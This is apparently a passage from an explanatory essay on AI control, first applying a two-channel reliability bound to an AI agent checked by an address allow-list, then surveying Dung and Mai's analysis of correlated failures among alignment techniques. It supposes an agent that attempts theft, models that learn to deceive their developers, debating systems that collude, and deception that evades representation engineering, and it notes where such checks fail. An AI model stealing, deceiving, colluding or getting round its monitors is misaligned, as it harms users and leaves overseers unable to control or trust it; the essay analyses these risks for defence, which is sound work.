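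Let $p_A$ be the chance that A fails on a random input, and $p_B$ the chance that B has any fault. An accident is possible only if A fails and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about B, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular input. Even if a faulty B fails whenever A does,

$$P(\text{accident}) \le p_A\, p_B.$$

Multiplying is valid here because $p_B$ is the probability that a fault exists, not the rate at which B fails.

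The argument could apply to an AI agent with a simple program that blocks transfers to any address not on an approved list. Suppose the agent attempts a theft once in 10,000 steps and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program has a fault. The chance of a theft is then at most 1 in 10 million per step. Over a million steps, the total risk is at most 0.1%, rather than the 10% you would get by adding up the risk from each step, because a program without faults never fails. This is a big advantage over voting, where the risk grows with every step.

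Both channels may still share a mistake, such as a thief's address on the approved list. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a separate probability, $C$, that a common fault exists:

$$P(\text{accident}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that a common fault always causes an accident. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability no lower than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. At that value, $C$ contributes about 100 times as much to the risk per step as the agent and the program do. Over a million steps, though, it adds only 1 in 100,000 to the 0.1%, because the fault either exists or doesn't, so its probability doesn't accumulate with each step.

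The hard part is writing the right rule. Littlewood and Rushby think incorrect requirements are the main source of failure in many safety-critical systems. They also report that analysts who used software to check a set of formal specifications written without such help found flaws in most of them. Like any check written in advance, the second channel can rule out only harms that someone has described precisely. It must also avoid blocking too many good actions, or operators will be tempted to switch it off.

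### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine different safety techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this depends heavily on how correlated the failures are. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they all failed under the same conditions.

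The joint-failure formula also applies here, with conditions in place of inputs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems learn to deceive their developers early in training. Three techniques each fail 90% of the time if this happens and 1% of the time otherwise. Each then fails about 9.9% of the time overall, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of about 0.1%. The true rate is 7.3%, because early deception makes all three likely to fail.

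Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. By their analysis, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- Models learn to deceive early in training.
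- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model, although the two systems could collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on a second AI system, but a model that learned to deceive early might evade it. Dung and Mai conclude that debate and representation engineering together would prevent almost all the failures they considered. But their table lists both as vulnerable to the last of the five conditions, along with every other technique except Scientist AI, a proposed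 system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They expect such a system to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong incentive not to use it.

The comparison rests on the two researchers' judgement, and they call it highly exploratory. A shared condition in their table doesn't mean that two techniques will always fail together when it occurs. To calculate how much protection a combination provides, a developer would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it. There are no reliable estimates of either.
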